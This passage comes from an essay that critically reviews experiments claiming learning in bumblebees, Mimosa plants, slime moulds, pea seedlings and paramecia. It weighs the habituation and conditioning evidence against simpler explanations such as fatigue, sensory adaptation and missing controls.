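Milius reports in *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* that ten bees watched the live demonstrator score three times. When tested themselves, these bees succeeded in 99% of trials, taking 47 seconds on average. The group that had watched a ball moved by the magnet succeeded in 78%, and the group with no demonstration in 34%. About two-thirds of the improvement over no demonstration therefore came from watching a ball move with no bee to imitate. The third group also had the chance to associate a ball at the centre with sugar, so that association alone does not explain the improvement.

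All three balls were now free to move, and the nearest was black. More surprisingly, most of the successful observers moved the nearest ball, although they had only seen a bee move the farthest one and had seen only yellow balls. In Scientific American's *Bees Learn Soccer from Their Buddies*, the neuroethologist Ken Cheng said this looked like "goal emulation", which means pursuing the result that another animal achieved without copying its actions.

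On a simpler account, the demonstration makes balls in general attractive, and a bee that already knows where the sugar appears goes there, meets the nearest ball first and tugs at it without comparing routes. The black ball does rule out a fixed attraction to yellow, but both accounts predict that the bee will use the nearest ball, and comparing the three groups does not distinguish between them. Moving the goal would, because a bee pursuing a result should take the ball to the new goal, while a bee that had learned to drag balls towards the centre should keep doing so.

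Bennett Galef, who studies social learning at McMaster University, told Milius that he wanted to know how untrained bees react to a ball. The question matters because, as the bumblebee specialist Dave Goulson told her, bees drag nest material while walking backwards and sometimes remove fat, almost ball-like grubs from the nest in much the same way. The observers in Loukola's first experiment also preferred to pull the ball backwards, even though the model bee had pushed it forwards. They may have adapted a movement they already used to a new purpose. A later ball-rolling experiment, *Prior associations affect bumblebees’ generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, trained bees to choose between two differently coloured balls by matching a sample. As its title indicates, what the bees had already learned affected how well they generalised, so the indifference to colour in 2017 may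 not be the rule.

### A puzzle too hard for one bee

In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) in Chittka's group gave bumblebees a box that they could open in two ways. They found that a trained bee's method spread through its colony, whichever of the two it was. But some bees in colonies without a demonstrator also opened the box, so a bee could learn the skill alone.

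Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, made the box harder. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that turned the lid and uncovered the sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. The demonstrators took about two days to train, and would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put extra sugar under it, which they later withdrew gradually.

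Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for at most 13 hours each. Five passed a test by opening a box alone, and two of the five went on to open ten or more. None had received sugar for moving the blue tab. Bridges and colleagues write that they were the first to show a non-human animal learning from another something it could not have worked out by itself. Many researchers regard that ability as the basis of human *cumulative culture*, in which each generation adds to what it inherits.

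The details suggest a simple mechanism. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, and others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. Ten observers were paired with squeezers and five with bees that pushed the tabs separately, and all five observers that succeeded had been paired with squeezers. Squeezing nearly merges the unrewarded step with the rewarded one, so a bee could learn both through ordinary association with sugar. An observer walking close behind a squeezing bee would also end up squeezing, without needing to imitate it. The researchers suggest this explanation themselves, and it is plausible, but the numbers are small. If technique made no difference, all five successes would still fall among the squeezers' partners about 8% of the time.

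In *Social learning and culture in bees*, Nityananda (2024) accepts the result but argues that it does not show cumulative culture, because the experimenters supplied the innovation and no observer improved on it. The demonstrator may have done little more than draw the observer to the tabs, where the observer could share the sugar and learn by association. Nityananda also argues that the successful observers were not imitating, because they followed their demonstrators no more than the unsuccessful ones did, but this overstates the evidence. Successful observers followed for about 35 seconds per session and unsuccessful ones for about 16, and with only 15 bees this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

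The colonies without demonstrators show that bees very rarely, if ever, solve the box alone, but not what the demonstrator contributed. Testing that would require a ghost control, in which an observer forages beside a box that opens by itself, with another bee present but idle. Bridges and colleagues only compared having a demonstrator with having none.

### Rolling balls for nothing

In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Dona and colleagues gave bees no reward for rolling balls. Bees on their way to food could pass through an area with small wooden balls, and many turned aside and rolled them repeatedly. Younger bees rolled more balls than older ones, much as young mammals play more than adults. The researchers call the rolling play and regard it as support for the idea that bees have positive feelings.

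Simpler explanations are that the bees were looking for food, clearing clutter or trying to mate. The researchers argue that the experiment's design and the bees' behaviour rule out all three. In their most useful test, bees found balls in a chamber of one colour and nothing in a chamber of another. When the bees later chose between the colours, they preferred the one where they had rolled balls. Something about that chamber was evidently rewarding, but it might have been having objects to explore rather than rolling them. A chamber with balls glued to the floor would be a stricter comparison than an empty one.

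Even if rolling balls is rewarding, the bee may not enjoy it. Work on bee "optimism" raises the same problem. Bumblebees that have just had an unexpected drop of sugar are more willing to try a flower whose colour lies between that of one that contained sugar and that of one that did not. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests that the sugar may simply have increased the bees' motivation to feed. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* replies that motivation is itself a mental state, so the critics have only replaced one mental explanation with another. That reply is weak, because a bee could be motivated to feed without feeling that motivation. The review makes a better reply by citing a newer experiment that compared motivation, attention and an emotion-like bias as explanations, and found the bias most likely.

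### Chittka's case and its critics

Chittka told BBC Science Focus, in *Footballing bees are expert problem solvers*, that the ball experiment put "the final nail in the coffin" of the old idea that small brains restrict insects to inflexible behaviour and simple learning. The evidence is much stronger against inflexible behaviour than against simple learning. Alem and Wen, in papers that Chittka co-wrote, both trace the bees' success to associations, and learning associations is simple learning even when it produces flexible behaviour.

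He has better support from an experiment in which bees changed their method. MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka (2020), in *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*, rewarded some bees for choosing the larger shapes and others for choosing the smaller. The bees first learned the relation between sizes. With more training they switched to a simpler rule, repeating a choice that had just been rewarded and changing after one that had not, while their scores continued to rise. A simple explanation of what a well-trained bee does may therefore not apply to how it first solved the task.

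Nityananda thinks the search for humanlike abilities distracts from the more interesting fact that simple mechanisms can solve hard problems. Bees would provide stronger evidence that they learn from each other as people do if they learned a task with no sugar involved, purely because another bee was present, or learned a complex task by watching before they had ever foraged. Those tests are fair, but they are less useful for deciding whether bees have minds, because animals with a much stronger reputation for intelligence also fall back on simple methods. Wen and colleagues point out that untrained dogs and cats fail the broken-string test, and that New Caledonian crows, which are famous for making tools, showed no preference for the connected string when they could not see the food coming closer.

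## Habituation in Mimosa plants and slime moulds

While the dispute over string-pulling in bumblebees is about how they learn it, researchers still disagree about whether plants and slime moulds learn at all. Much of the evidence concerns habituation, which requires only a repeatable stimulus and a measurable response, so it is practical to study in organisms that are hard to train.

### Ten characteristics

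The neuroscientists Richard Thompson and William Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation in 1966. In August 2007 a group of habituation researchers met to revise the list. Their paper, *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008), changed only a few of the characteristics substantially and added a tenth, long-term habituation.

| Characteristic | What the experimenter observes |
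|---|---|
| Decline | The response weakens with repetition until it levels off |
| Spontaneous recovery | The response returns, at least partly, after a rest |
| Potentiation | After several rounds of repetition and rest, the response weakens faster or further |
| Frequency | More frequent stimuli weaken the response faster or further, and it then recovers sooner |
| Intensity | Weaker stimuli produce a faster or larger decline, and very strong ones may produce none |
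| Hidden accumulation | Stimuli still have an effect after the response has levelled off, such as delaying its recovery |
| Stimulus specificity | The decline is partly specific to the repeated stimulus |
| Dishabituation | After a different stimulus, the response to the original one increases again |
| Habituation of dishabituation | The different stimulus loses this effect when the experimenter repeats it |
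| Long-term habituation | Some of the change lasts for hours, days or weeks |

Several of these help to rule out two simpler explanations of a declining response, a tired muscle (*motor fatigue*) and a dulled sense (*sensory adaptation*). Suppose a snail pulls in its horns whenever someone taps the board it is on, but stops after thirty taps. If it still pulls them in at a puff of air, the response shows stimulus specificity, and fatigue is not the reason it stopped, because its muscles still work. But taps and air may act on different sense organs, and the one for taps could still be dulled. If the snail pulls in its horns again at the next tap after the puff, that is dishabituation. It counts against both explanations, because a puff of air should not rest a muscle or sharpen a dulled sense.

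Recovery after a rest is weaker evidence of habituation, since tired muscles and dulled senses recover too. It mainly shows that the stimulus did no lasting damage. The speed of recovery is more useful, because rapid tapping should tire a muscle more and slow its recovery, whereas a habituated response recovers sooner after rapid stimulation.

### Dropping potted plants

People noticed long ago that *Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves less readily when a disturbance is repeated. *G. T. Fechner (1848): Plants as sentient living beings* credits the German scientist Gustav Fechner with the observation. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* describes an early test, by the Indian physicist J. C. Bose, of whether the weaker response is specific to the repeated stimulus. His plants had stopped responding to drops of water but still responded to a finger. But a finger may press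 harder than a drop of water, and the best-known modern experiment has the same problem.

Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, put each potted plant in a holder on a steel rail, raised it 15 cm and let it fall onto a foam base. One drop closed all the leaves. On the training day, 56 plants each received seven series of 60 drops over just over six hours. An observer measured three leaves on each plant from tip to tip before and immediately after a series. The score was the width after the series as a percentage of the width before it, so a high score meant that the leaves were open after the sixtieth drop.

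The leaves began to reopen after only four to six drops, and later in the day they stopped closing altogether. Plants in dim light habituated faster and opened their leaves more fully than plants in bright light. Gagliano and colleagues had predicted this, because a *Mimosa* with closed leaves photosynthesises up to 40% less, and that loss does the most harm to a plant short of light.

Gagliano and colleagues then shook the plants at 250 revolutions per minute for five seconds, and the leaves closed about as far as those of untrained plants after a single drop. Ten minutes later the plants received their last 60 drops, after which their leaves were as open as they had been before the shaking. The researchers concluded that the plants had habituated and were not simply tired.

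In 2018 the psychologist Robert Biegler published a comment arguing that the evidence for habituation in *Mimosa* was insufficient. Gagliano, Charles Abramson and Martial Depczynski replied that the experiment had shown a progressive decline, shown that it was specific to the stimulus, and distinguished it from adaptation and fatigue. The decline is clear, but the other two claims depend on how much the shaking test can prove.

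Gagliano and colleagues describe that test as dishabituation, but it is closer to a test of stimulus specificity. Dishabituation requires a stronger response to the original stimulus, the drop, and they recorded none after the shaking. The plants may have responded briefly to the first few drops, but the researchers would have missed it because they took their measurement after the sixtieth.

The test makes fatigue unlikely, since leaves that fold when shaken have not lost the ability to fold. Sensory adaptation is harder to exclude. The researchers chose a shake that closed an untrained plant's leaves as effectively as a drop, but a drop already closes them completely, so a far stronger stimulus would have looked just as effective. A sensor that had become too insensitive to register a drop might still register five seconds of shaking. Training a second group of plants with shaking and then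 testing them with a drop would have settled the matter, because the shake cannot be both stronger and weaker than the drop.

A simpler explanation for the effect of light is also possible, because the dim-light plants may have differed in how they moved as well as, or instead of, how they learned. The review *Habituation* argues that researchers comparing training procedures need to give every group a common test. The dim-light and bright-light plants lived in different conditions throughout the training day, and *The transcriptional mechanism behind Mimosa pudica leaf folding* (Buti, Checcucci and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that dim light can itself slow or stop leaf folding.

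### Did the plants remember for a month?

A tired leaf or a dulled sensor should recover within days, so a lasting effect would count against both explanations. Gagliano and colleagues tested some plants after six days without disturbance. The dim-light plants scored as high as they had at the end of training, while the scores of the bright-light plants had fallen by 23%.

These scores also came from the end of a series of 60 drops. The researchers acknowledge that a plant that had forgotten everything could have habituated again during the test. Relearning would count as long-term habituation if it were faster than the original learning, and there is weak evidence that it was. Some plants did not close fully when dropped on the sixth day, and others reopened after two or three drops instead of four to six. But the researchers made these observations in passing, without a systematic count.

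The most famous claim is that the plants remembered for 28 days. To test this, the researchers swapped the plants between dim and bright light, left them alone for four weeks and repeated the training. After the first 60 drops of the repeat, the plants moved to bright light scored no differently from the end of their original training. However, they also scored no differently from the end of their first series a month earlier, when they had no previous training, so complete forgetting would produce the same result.

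The plants that had moved to dim light scored higher than before, but dim-light plants had kept their leaves more open from the start. Gagliano and colleagues point out that both groups were also less variable on retraining, by 85% and 63%, and argue that this excludes rapid relearning. But the plants were a month older by then, and age could have changed their responses. The control plants don't rule this out, because they received only one drop instead of 60. Month-long memory is possible, but establishing it would require a comparison with untrained plants of the same age, in the same light, that receive all 60 drops.

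Buti and colleagues, including Stefano Mancuso from the 2014 team, repeated the drops and found that light-driven photosynthesis was less efficient in dropped plants than in undisturbed ones. They suggest that a shortage of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, might limit both photosynthesis and folding, though they call the idea speculative. The shaking test counts against a simple version of this idea, because the 2014 plants still had enough energy to fold when shaken.

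They also found that one drop changed the activity of 789 gene transcripts, and repeated drops changed 4,907, many of them connected with stress. This is some evidence against the idea that the plants had come to treat the drops as harmless. But the researchers collected leaves from the plants dropped once within seconds, and from those dropped repeatedly about ten minutes after the treatment began, so some of the difference may be due to the extra time rather than the extra drops. They also sampled whole leaves rather than the pulvinus, the joint that moves the leaf, so we can't tell from the gene data why the leaves stopped folding.

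### Slime moulds on a bitter bridge

The evidence from slime moulds is stronger, largely because the experimenters used two stimuli and tested slime moulds habituated to each one with the other. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) worked with *Physarum polycephalum*, which creeps towards food and slows when it meets quinine, a bitter repellent. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. Each day a slime mould had to cross a bridge of agar jelly, with or without quinine, to reach fresh food. The experimenters then moved the food patch, with the slime mould on it, to a new arena for the next day's crossing. They used 250 slime moulds in three groups and timed each crossing from the moment the slime mould's leading edge entered the bridge.

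The moulds crossed the quinine bridge faster with repeated experience. After two days of crossing plain bridges, they were slow to cross quinine again, an effect called spontaneous recovery. Previous quinine crossings did not change how fast they crossed a plain bridge, so training had not simply made them faster in general.

Reid adds that the experiment also worked with caffeine, and that moulds habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, while those habituated to caffeine still avoided quinine. The *Mimosa* experiment lacked this two-way comparison. If caffeine were just a stronger repellent, moulds used to quinine might still avoid it, but moulds used to caffeine should have tolerated quinine. The result rules out fatigue and a general loss of sensitivity, but quinine and caffeine could each have a separate receptor that becomes less sensitive with exposure.

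Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, count seven of the ten characteristics of habituation in the slime mould research, including dishabituation. They also repeated the quinine experiment, with less clear results. One typical mould took 285 minutes to cross the quinine bridge on the first day and 150 on the fourth, while a typical mould on a plain agar bridge took 110 minutes on both days. But across all the moulds, the increase in speed on quinine was not statistically significant. It became significant only when the researchers divided each speed by the average for moulds tested on plain bridges on the same date, and those moulds had slowed down over the days.

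Adjusting for conditions on the day is reasonable, since temperature, draughts and the parent culture can affect a slime mould. But after that adjustment, part of the apparent learning consists of trained moulds keeping up their speed while untrained ones slowed down. The area the moulds covered is more convincing evidence of learning. On the first day, the trained moulds crossed the quinine as a thin string, and by the fourth they spread over it in a broad sheet, while those on plain agar changed little.

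### Does stored salt count as a memory?

Vogel and Dussutour also reported in 2016 that one slime mould could pass habituation to another. They put a habituated mould next to an unhabituated one from the same clone and let them fuse into a single cell. The arms that then crossed the repellent bridge were as likely to grow from the unhabituated side as from the habituated one. Vogel and Dussutour concluded that the unhabituated mould had acquired a learned behaviour. Reid objects that the contents of the two moulds had mixed after the fusion, so there was no separate mould to acquire anything.

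His objection is sound, but the experiment still indicates that whatever changes the behaviour can spread through a fused cell, as a dissolved substance would. In 2019 Boussard and colleagues identified salt as a candidate. Their slime moulds became habituated to salt after absorbing large amounts of it, and the salt spread throughout the cell. The team called the absorbed salt a "circulating memory".

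Reid defines memory as the means by which information is stored and retrieved. The salt seems to qualify, because the amount inside the cell depends on past exposure and changes what the cell does next. It can count as memory even though it is only a chemical, since memories in a brain also consist of physical changes. The definition is broad, though, and Reid also applies it to his computer.

A better objection is that a cell already full of salt may lose less water to a salty bridge, so the bridge may do it less harm. The cell would then cross sooner because crossing had become safer, much as tanned skin burns less easily without remembering the sun. If the bridge is as harmful as ever, and the stored salt only makes the mould less inclined to avoid it, there is a stronger case for calling the salt a record of past crossings. Measuring how much the same bridge damages moulds with and without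 stored salt would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Smith-Ferguson and colleagues exposed slime moulds to salt repeatedly and found that the moulds avoided it more, not less. According to Reid, they suggested that more salt had built up in their moulds than in those of the earlier study, which used one long exposure. If a moderate amount of salt reduces avoidance and a larger amount increases it, the moulds' behaviour looks more like a response to the dose than like learning that the bridge was safe.

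Yoneoka and Takamatsu argue that the absorbed chemical cannot be the whole memory. A slime mould moves its contents through a network of tubes, and over four days of quinine exposure this network usually changed from a branching tree to a mesh. On the fifth day, before the moulds crossed the bridge, the researchers cut some networks into three parts and let the wounds heal, and rotated other moulds by 90 or 180 degrees. These moulds should have kept their quinine, yet they crossed more slowly and covered less of the bridge than undisturbed moulds. Cutting made little difference to the area covered by moulds that had never been exposed to quinine.

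The turned moulds are more interesting because nobody had wounded them. But a turned mould may still retain what it stored and be unable to act on it, because its tubes point the wrong way to drive the cell across the bridge. Yoneoka and Takamatsu allow for this when they suggest that the stored chemical changes the state of the cell and the network turns that change into behaviour. They expected faster pulsing in the mesh to link the two, but found no direct correlation between pulsing and crossing.

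### Cold spells on the hour

An experiment by Saigusa and colleagues (2008) is harder to explain by absorption, because it involved an interval of time, which can't enter a cell as salt can. As Reid describes it, they exposed slime moulds to short spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals, such as once an hour. The moulds slowed down each time. After three spells the experimenters stopped, but the moulds still slowed down when the fourth was due. When the cold stayed away, they returned to normal movement. Six hours later, a single cold spell brought back the periodic slowing.

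Reid suggests that the moulds may time intervals with their own internal rhythms, as rats are thought to do, though nobody has tested this. This might work if the cell contained many chemical rhythms of different lengths, and hourly cold strengthened those that repeat about once an hour and brought them into step. Together, these rhythms would slow the cell an hour after the last cold spell, then gradually drift out of step. A later cold spell could bring them back into step. The memory would then be the extra strength of the hourly rhythms, and the cell would have no separate record of how long an hour is.

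The slowing at the fourth hour looks like a mistake, which is one sign of a representation. A sceptic can reply that a swing also keeps moving after someone stops pushing it, and that this motion is not a mistake about whether anyone is still pushing. The case for representation would be stronger if the mould could use the interval in some other way, for instance by leaving an exposed patch of food shortly before the cold was due.

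### How little it takes to habituate

In 2024 Lina Eckert and colleagues showed with mathematical models that small biochemical circuits can reproduce several characteristics of habituation. A simpler example than theirs, with only one substance, can reproduce some of them. In this example, each stimulus adds one unit of an inhibitor to a cell, and half of the inhibitor breaks down before the next stimulus. The strength of the response is 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the amount of inhibitor present when the stimulus arrives.

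At the first stimulus there is no inhibitor, so the response is at full strength. At the second, *x* is 0.5 and the response falls to 67%. The next two responses are 57% and 53%, and the response eventually levels off at 50%. If the next stimulus then comes after five intervals, most of the inhibitor has gone and the response is back to 94%. If the stimuli come twice as often, the response levels off at about 29%. The cell's response therefore declines with repetition, recovers spontaneously, and declines further when stimuli are more frequent. If a second inhibitor broke down more slowly, some of it would remain when the next series of stimuli began, which could produce potentiation and long-term habituation.

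However, this cell fails one part of the test. A habituated response should recover sooner after frequent stimulation, but this cell's response takes longer to recover because there is more inhibitor to clear. The same arithmetic would also describe a muscle that tires and then recovers with rest. This is a good reason to compare recovery after fast and slow stimulation, rather than rely on seeing the response decline and return.

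Nishi and colleagues built a model of the quinine bridge experiment. They divide the slime mould into a front and a rear, each with its own internal pressure, and make its speed proportional to the rear pressure minus the front pressure. Quinine alters the production and breakdown of a chemical that controls the front pressure and also diffuses to the rear. Each day starts with the two pressures left over from the day before, which are the model's only memory. The model reproduces the faster crossings, the recovery after plain bridges and the unchanged speed on plain agar. But they fitted it to the same data, so its success shows that the mechanism is possible, not that slime moulds use it.

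The checklist defines habituation by behaviour, so a slime mould that meets it has habituated, however simple the chemistry. A simple mechanism did not disqualify a bee from counting either. But counting dots required a bee to respond to number despite changes in size and shape, whereas a single chemical that builds up and breaks down can produce much of habituation. Many cells could be expected to habituate whether or not they had any richer abilities, so finding that one does is weak evidence of cognition. Yoneoka and Takamatsu say that they are not using "habituation" in its original psychological sense.

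Habituation in plants would be stronger evidence of cognition if there were evidence that it shares an origin with habituation in animals. Gagliano and colleagues point to calcium signalling, which contributes to memory in animals and might do so in *Mimosa*. But they also say that calcium signals regulate many functions in all organisms. The presence of these signals in both plants and animals therefore does not show that the two share a mechanism for learning.

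Some habituation is harder to explain by a build-up of chemicals. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that an animal's habituation can be specific to the context where it occurred, which suggests that the animal has associated the stimulus with its surroundings. An inhibitor that merely accumulated would weaken the response in any context. Moving Gagliano's plants to a different light did not bring back their response to the drops, so their habituation showed no such dependence on context.

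## Associative learning claimed in pea seedlings and single cells

A single chemical that builds up and breaks down can make a cell habituate, but it cannot so easily produce associative learning, which requires a response to the relation between two events. For most of the twentieth century, researchers credited only animals with this ability. The psychologist Beatrice Gelber claimed to have found it in a single-celled pond organism in 1952, and Monica Gagliano's group claimed to have found it in pea seedlings in 2016. Other researchers repeated both experiments and were not convinced.

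### What a conditioning experiment has to show

In Pavlov's experiments, a dog heard a metronome shortly before it got food, and after enough repetitions it salivated at the metronome alone. Psychologists call the metronome the *conditioned stimulus* and the food the *unconditioned stimulus*, but I will call them the "cue" and the "reward". The reward has to produce a response by itself, because that is the response the cue comes to produce.

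Salivating at the metronome does not prove that the dog has learned anything, because it may have salivated at the sound before training. The experimenter therefore has to check beforehand that the cue is neutral. An observer who knows which dogs were trained may also see more saliva in those dogs, so whoever scores the result should not know which dogs those are.

Experimenters also need a comparison group that gets the same cues and rewards unpaired, in case repeated feeding alone has made the dog more excitable. The simplest method is to keep cue and reward well apart in time, but a dog that never gets food near the metronome might learn that the sound means no food. The psychologist Robert Rescorla's "truly random control" avoids this by timing cue and reward independently of each other.

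Suppose a dog gets food in a fraction *p* of the minutes when the metronome sounds and a fraction *q* of the minutes when it does not. The difference, *p* − *q*, is called the *contingency*. For a trained dog, *p* might be 0.8 and *q* zero. For a dog in the random control, both might be 0.4. The second dog also hears the metronome before food fairly often, but it cannot use the sound to predict food, because the contingency is zero. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) points out that animals do not become conditioned to a cue when the reward is just as frequent without it. Psychologists did not yet know this when they were arguing about Gelber's work.

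Early attempts to condition plants, mostly in the 1960s, fell short of these standards. *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) reports that they generally found no conditioning, and that the few that did lacked the controls to exclude other explanations. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review by Adelman which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results.

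### Peas in a Y-shaped maze

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, slowed the procedure down to suit a plant. They fitted a Y-shaped plastic pipe over each potted pea seedling, so that the seedling would have to grow into one arm or the other. The reward was blue light, which peas grow towards, and the cue was a draught from a small fan. In one pilot, all ten seedlings grew towards a light that stayed in the same arm. In another, 30 seedlings had a light in each arm and a fan in only one. The fan made no significant difference to where they grew, so the cue seemed to be neutral.

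Training took three days, with three sessions a day and darkness in between. In each session the fan blew for 90 minutes, and the light came on 60 minutes after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. For some seedlings the fan and light were always in the same arm, and for others they were always in opposite arms. The experimenters moved both from session to session, so that only the fan indicated where the light would appear. By the fourth day the seedlings were about 1 cm below the fork. They were now kept in the dark, some with the fan and the controls without it.

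On this last day, the experimenters placed the fan so that it "predicted" light in the arm opposite the one last lit. A seedling that had learned the association should therefore have grown away from the last light. Because the two kinds of training required one group to grow towards the fan and the other away from it, neither attraction nor aversion to moving air could explain success in both groups.

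A second experiment used only the same-arm training but shifted the plants' day-night cycle, so that the sessions fell within their day, partly outside it, or in their night. The table shows how many seedlings in each group grew towards the arm last lit. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | No fan on the last day | Fan on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, same arm | 10 of 10 | 5 of 13 |
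| First experiment, opposite arms | 9 of 9 | 4 of 13 |
| Second experiment, plants' day | 10 of 10 | 7 of 18 |
| Second experiment, partly outside their day | 6 of 13 | 9 of 17 |
| Second experiment, plants' night | 7 of 10 | 12 of 15 |

In the three groups trained during their day, all 29 controls grew towards where the light had last been, while 28 of the 44 seedlings with a fan grew the other way. Gagliano and colleagues called this the first unequivocal evidence that plants learn by association. They suggested that the plants trained at other times had failed because looking for light at night is not worth the energy.

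The difference between seedlings with and without the fan is far too large to be chance. But a fan that merely disrupted the seedlings' response to the last light would also produce a large difference, because the seedlings would then scatter between the two arms. Markel calls this possibility "fan-induced amnesia". Excluding it requires the seedlings to do better than chance, and a score of at least 28 out of 44 would occur by chance nearly 5% of the time. This evidence is suggestive, but much weaker than the comparison with the controls. The pilot with two lights does not help exclude amnesia, because neither arm was the last one lit, so the seedlings had nothing to forget.

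The plants trained at night are some evidence against the idea that the fan disrupts growth towards the last light. The fan blew just as hard on them, yet 12 of 15 still grew towards the last light. If the fan does disrupt this response, it must do so only at certain times in the plant's daily cycle. A group trained with light alone and first exposed to the fan on the last day would have tested this more directly. The experiment also had no control group trained with the fan placed at random relative to the light.

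The first experiment gave every seedling the same schedule, with the last light in the left arm, so an asymmetry in the room could have been mistaken for a response to light. But the second experiment used mirror-image schedules, and all ten daytime controls still grew towards the last light.

### Markel's replication and the exchange that followed

Kasey Markel, a plant biologist at the University of California, Davis, repeated the first experiment with 203 seedlings in the four main groups, compared with 73 in the original. Markel also tightened the blinding. In 2016, one observer had called out which arm each seedling was in, while the observer who had set up the test wrote it down next to the treatment. Markel removed the fans and lights and shuffled the plants, then waited in another room while an observer who had no other role in the experiment scored them.

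Markel found that the fan made no significant difference to where the seedlings grew. If the fan had no effect, chance would still produce differences at least as large as the observed ones more than a third of the time, in both the same-arm and the opposite-arm groups.

More surprisingly, the controls had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, although the whole design depends on that response. The tendency was statistically significant in just one of the two control groups. Another 27 seedlings, trained with a moving light and no fan, did not differ significantly from an even split.

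That makes the null result difficult to interpret. Markel acknowledges that the variation among the controls made any learning harder to detect. It also spoiled the test for fan-induced amnesia. Markel added a group that the original experiment lacked, plants trained with light alone and exposed to the fan only on the last day, and found no significant effect of the fan. But because the response barely occurred even without the fan, this doesn't rule out that the fan disrupts it.

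Markel excluded about 40% of the plants from the analysis, mostly because they reached the fork too early or too late. Gagliano and colleagues do not mention any exclusions in their 2016 paper. If they had similar losses, it matters who decided which seedlings to leave out and whether that person knew which group each seedling was in.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel's experiment could not have detected learning. A reward has to produce its response reliably, as food makes a dog salivate, and they argued that light did not reliably make Markel's plants grow towards it. They pointed out that their own plants had also failed to learn at the times of day when their growth towards light was weak. They suspected that stray light had interfered with Markel's experiment. Their own mazes had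 stood about 20 cm apart in a dark room of 5.3 square metres, while Markel's were packed into a cabinet of 1.5 square metres, where light could leak between mazes or reflect off the walls.

Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, answered that the perfect response of the original controls was what needed explaining. Most experiments on growth towards light use at least three hours of light from one side. The peas got one hour, after earlier sessions with light from the opposite direction, and the light came from nearly overhead, which bends a stem less. Seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a common laboratory plant, have barely begun to bend after an hour. Growing stems also sway, so a pea could easily lose a slight bend before it reached the fork many hours later.

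Markel conceded that the closer spacing had raised the background level of stray light. But all the lamps came on together, so each plant got stray light only while the much brighter lamp in its own maze was on. When Markel adjusted images of the two chambers to a common scale, most of the apparent difference in brightness seemed to come from the cameras.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the original controls. Even if 80% of seedlings naturally grew towards the last light, 29 in a row would do so only about once in 650 attempts. Something in the Australian set-up must have produced the result, whether or not it was the light. Markel had to use a different variety of pea, and says that Gagliano did not respond to requests for the lamp model. Markel also describes the fans as equally strong, although the published speeds are 5,000 revolutions per minute for the original fan and 10,000 for the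 replacement.

Gagliano and colleagues are right that a weak reward would prevent learning, but where a seedling ends up a day later is a poor measure of whether the light worked as a reward. Food can be used to condition a dog because the dog salivates when the food arrives, whether or not it is still salivating the next morning. Markel's seedlings may likewise have bent towards the light in every session and straightened afterwards. Neither team measured bending during training, so nobody knows, but filming the seedlings in infrared might settle it.

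Nobody seems to have published another attempt since. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, recommends that researchers describe a phenomenon first, then find its mechanism, and only then ask whether cognitive terms are justified. Research on learning in peas is still at the first step, because it is unclear whether there is a phenomenon to describe.

### Beatrice Gelber's paramecia

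*Paramecium aurelia* is a slipper-shaped single cell that swims by beating the hairs on its surface and feeds on bacteria. Gelber began training these cells as a graduate student at Indiana University, where she had enrolled after the youngest of her three children left for college, though her thesis was on muscle contraction.

In the experiments she published in 1952, which Gershman and colleagues describe, she repeatedly lowered a platinum wire into a dish of paramecia for 15 seconds, coating it with bacteria every third time. She then lowered a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. More clung than before training. There was no such increase among untrained cells or cells that had been exposed only to a clean wire. *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?* (2021) reports that she added a comparison with cells that had received the food without the wire in a 1957 paper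 in *Science*.

These controls cover the wire alone and the food alone, but not the two given at unrelated times. They also do not rule out a simple explanation that involves no learning. A wire coated with bacteria leaves some of them in the water. If these bacteria stay near where the wire goes in, the paramecia may gather there to feed, and some will end up on the clean wire.

Donald Jensen, another psychologist who studied paramecia, pressed this objection in 1957. He took samples from the dish after training and found many bacteria near the wire's position but not further away. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the dish between trials and Jensen had used bacterial concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers. Jensen said her stirring was too gentle to disperse the bacteria.

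Jensen also objected to Gelber's comparison of her paramecia to a hungry dog with a dish of steak. He thought an earthworm eating its way blindly through the soil was a better comparison. Another psychologist, Kellogg, remarked that the earthworm was a poor choice, since there was ample evidence that worms can learn.

Katz and Deterline then repeated the experiment and got Gelber's result. But when they stirred the dish vigorously after the last training trial and tested the cells again, the response disappeared. They concluded that stirring had scattered the bacteria that were attracting the cells.

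Gershman and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which stirring spread food through the dish, so the wire no longer indicated where food was. This raised *q*, as defined above, until the contingency disappeared, and animals stop responding to a cue under those conditions. They also quote the psychologist James McConnell, who observed that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze just after being shaken hard.

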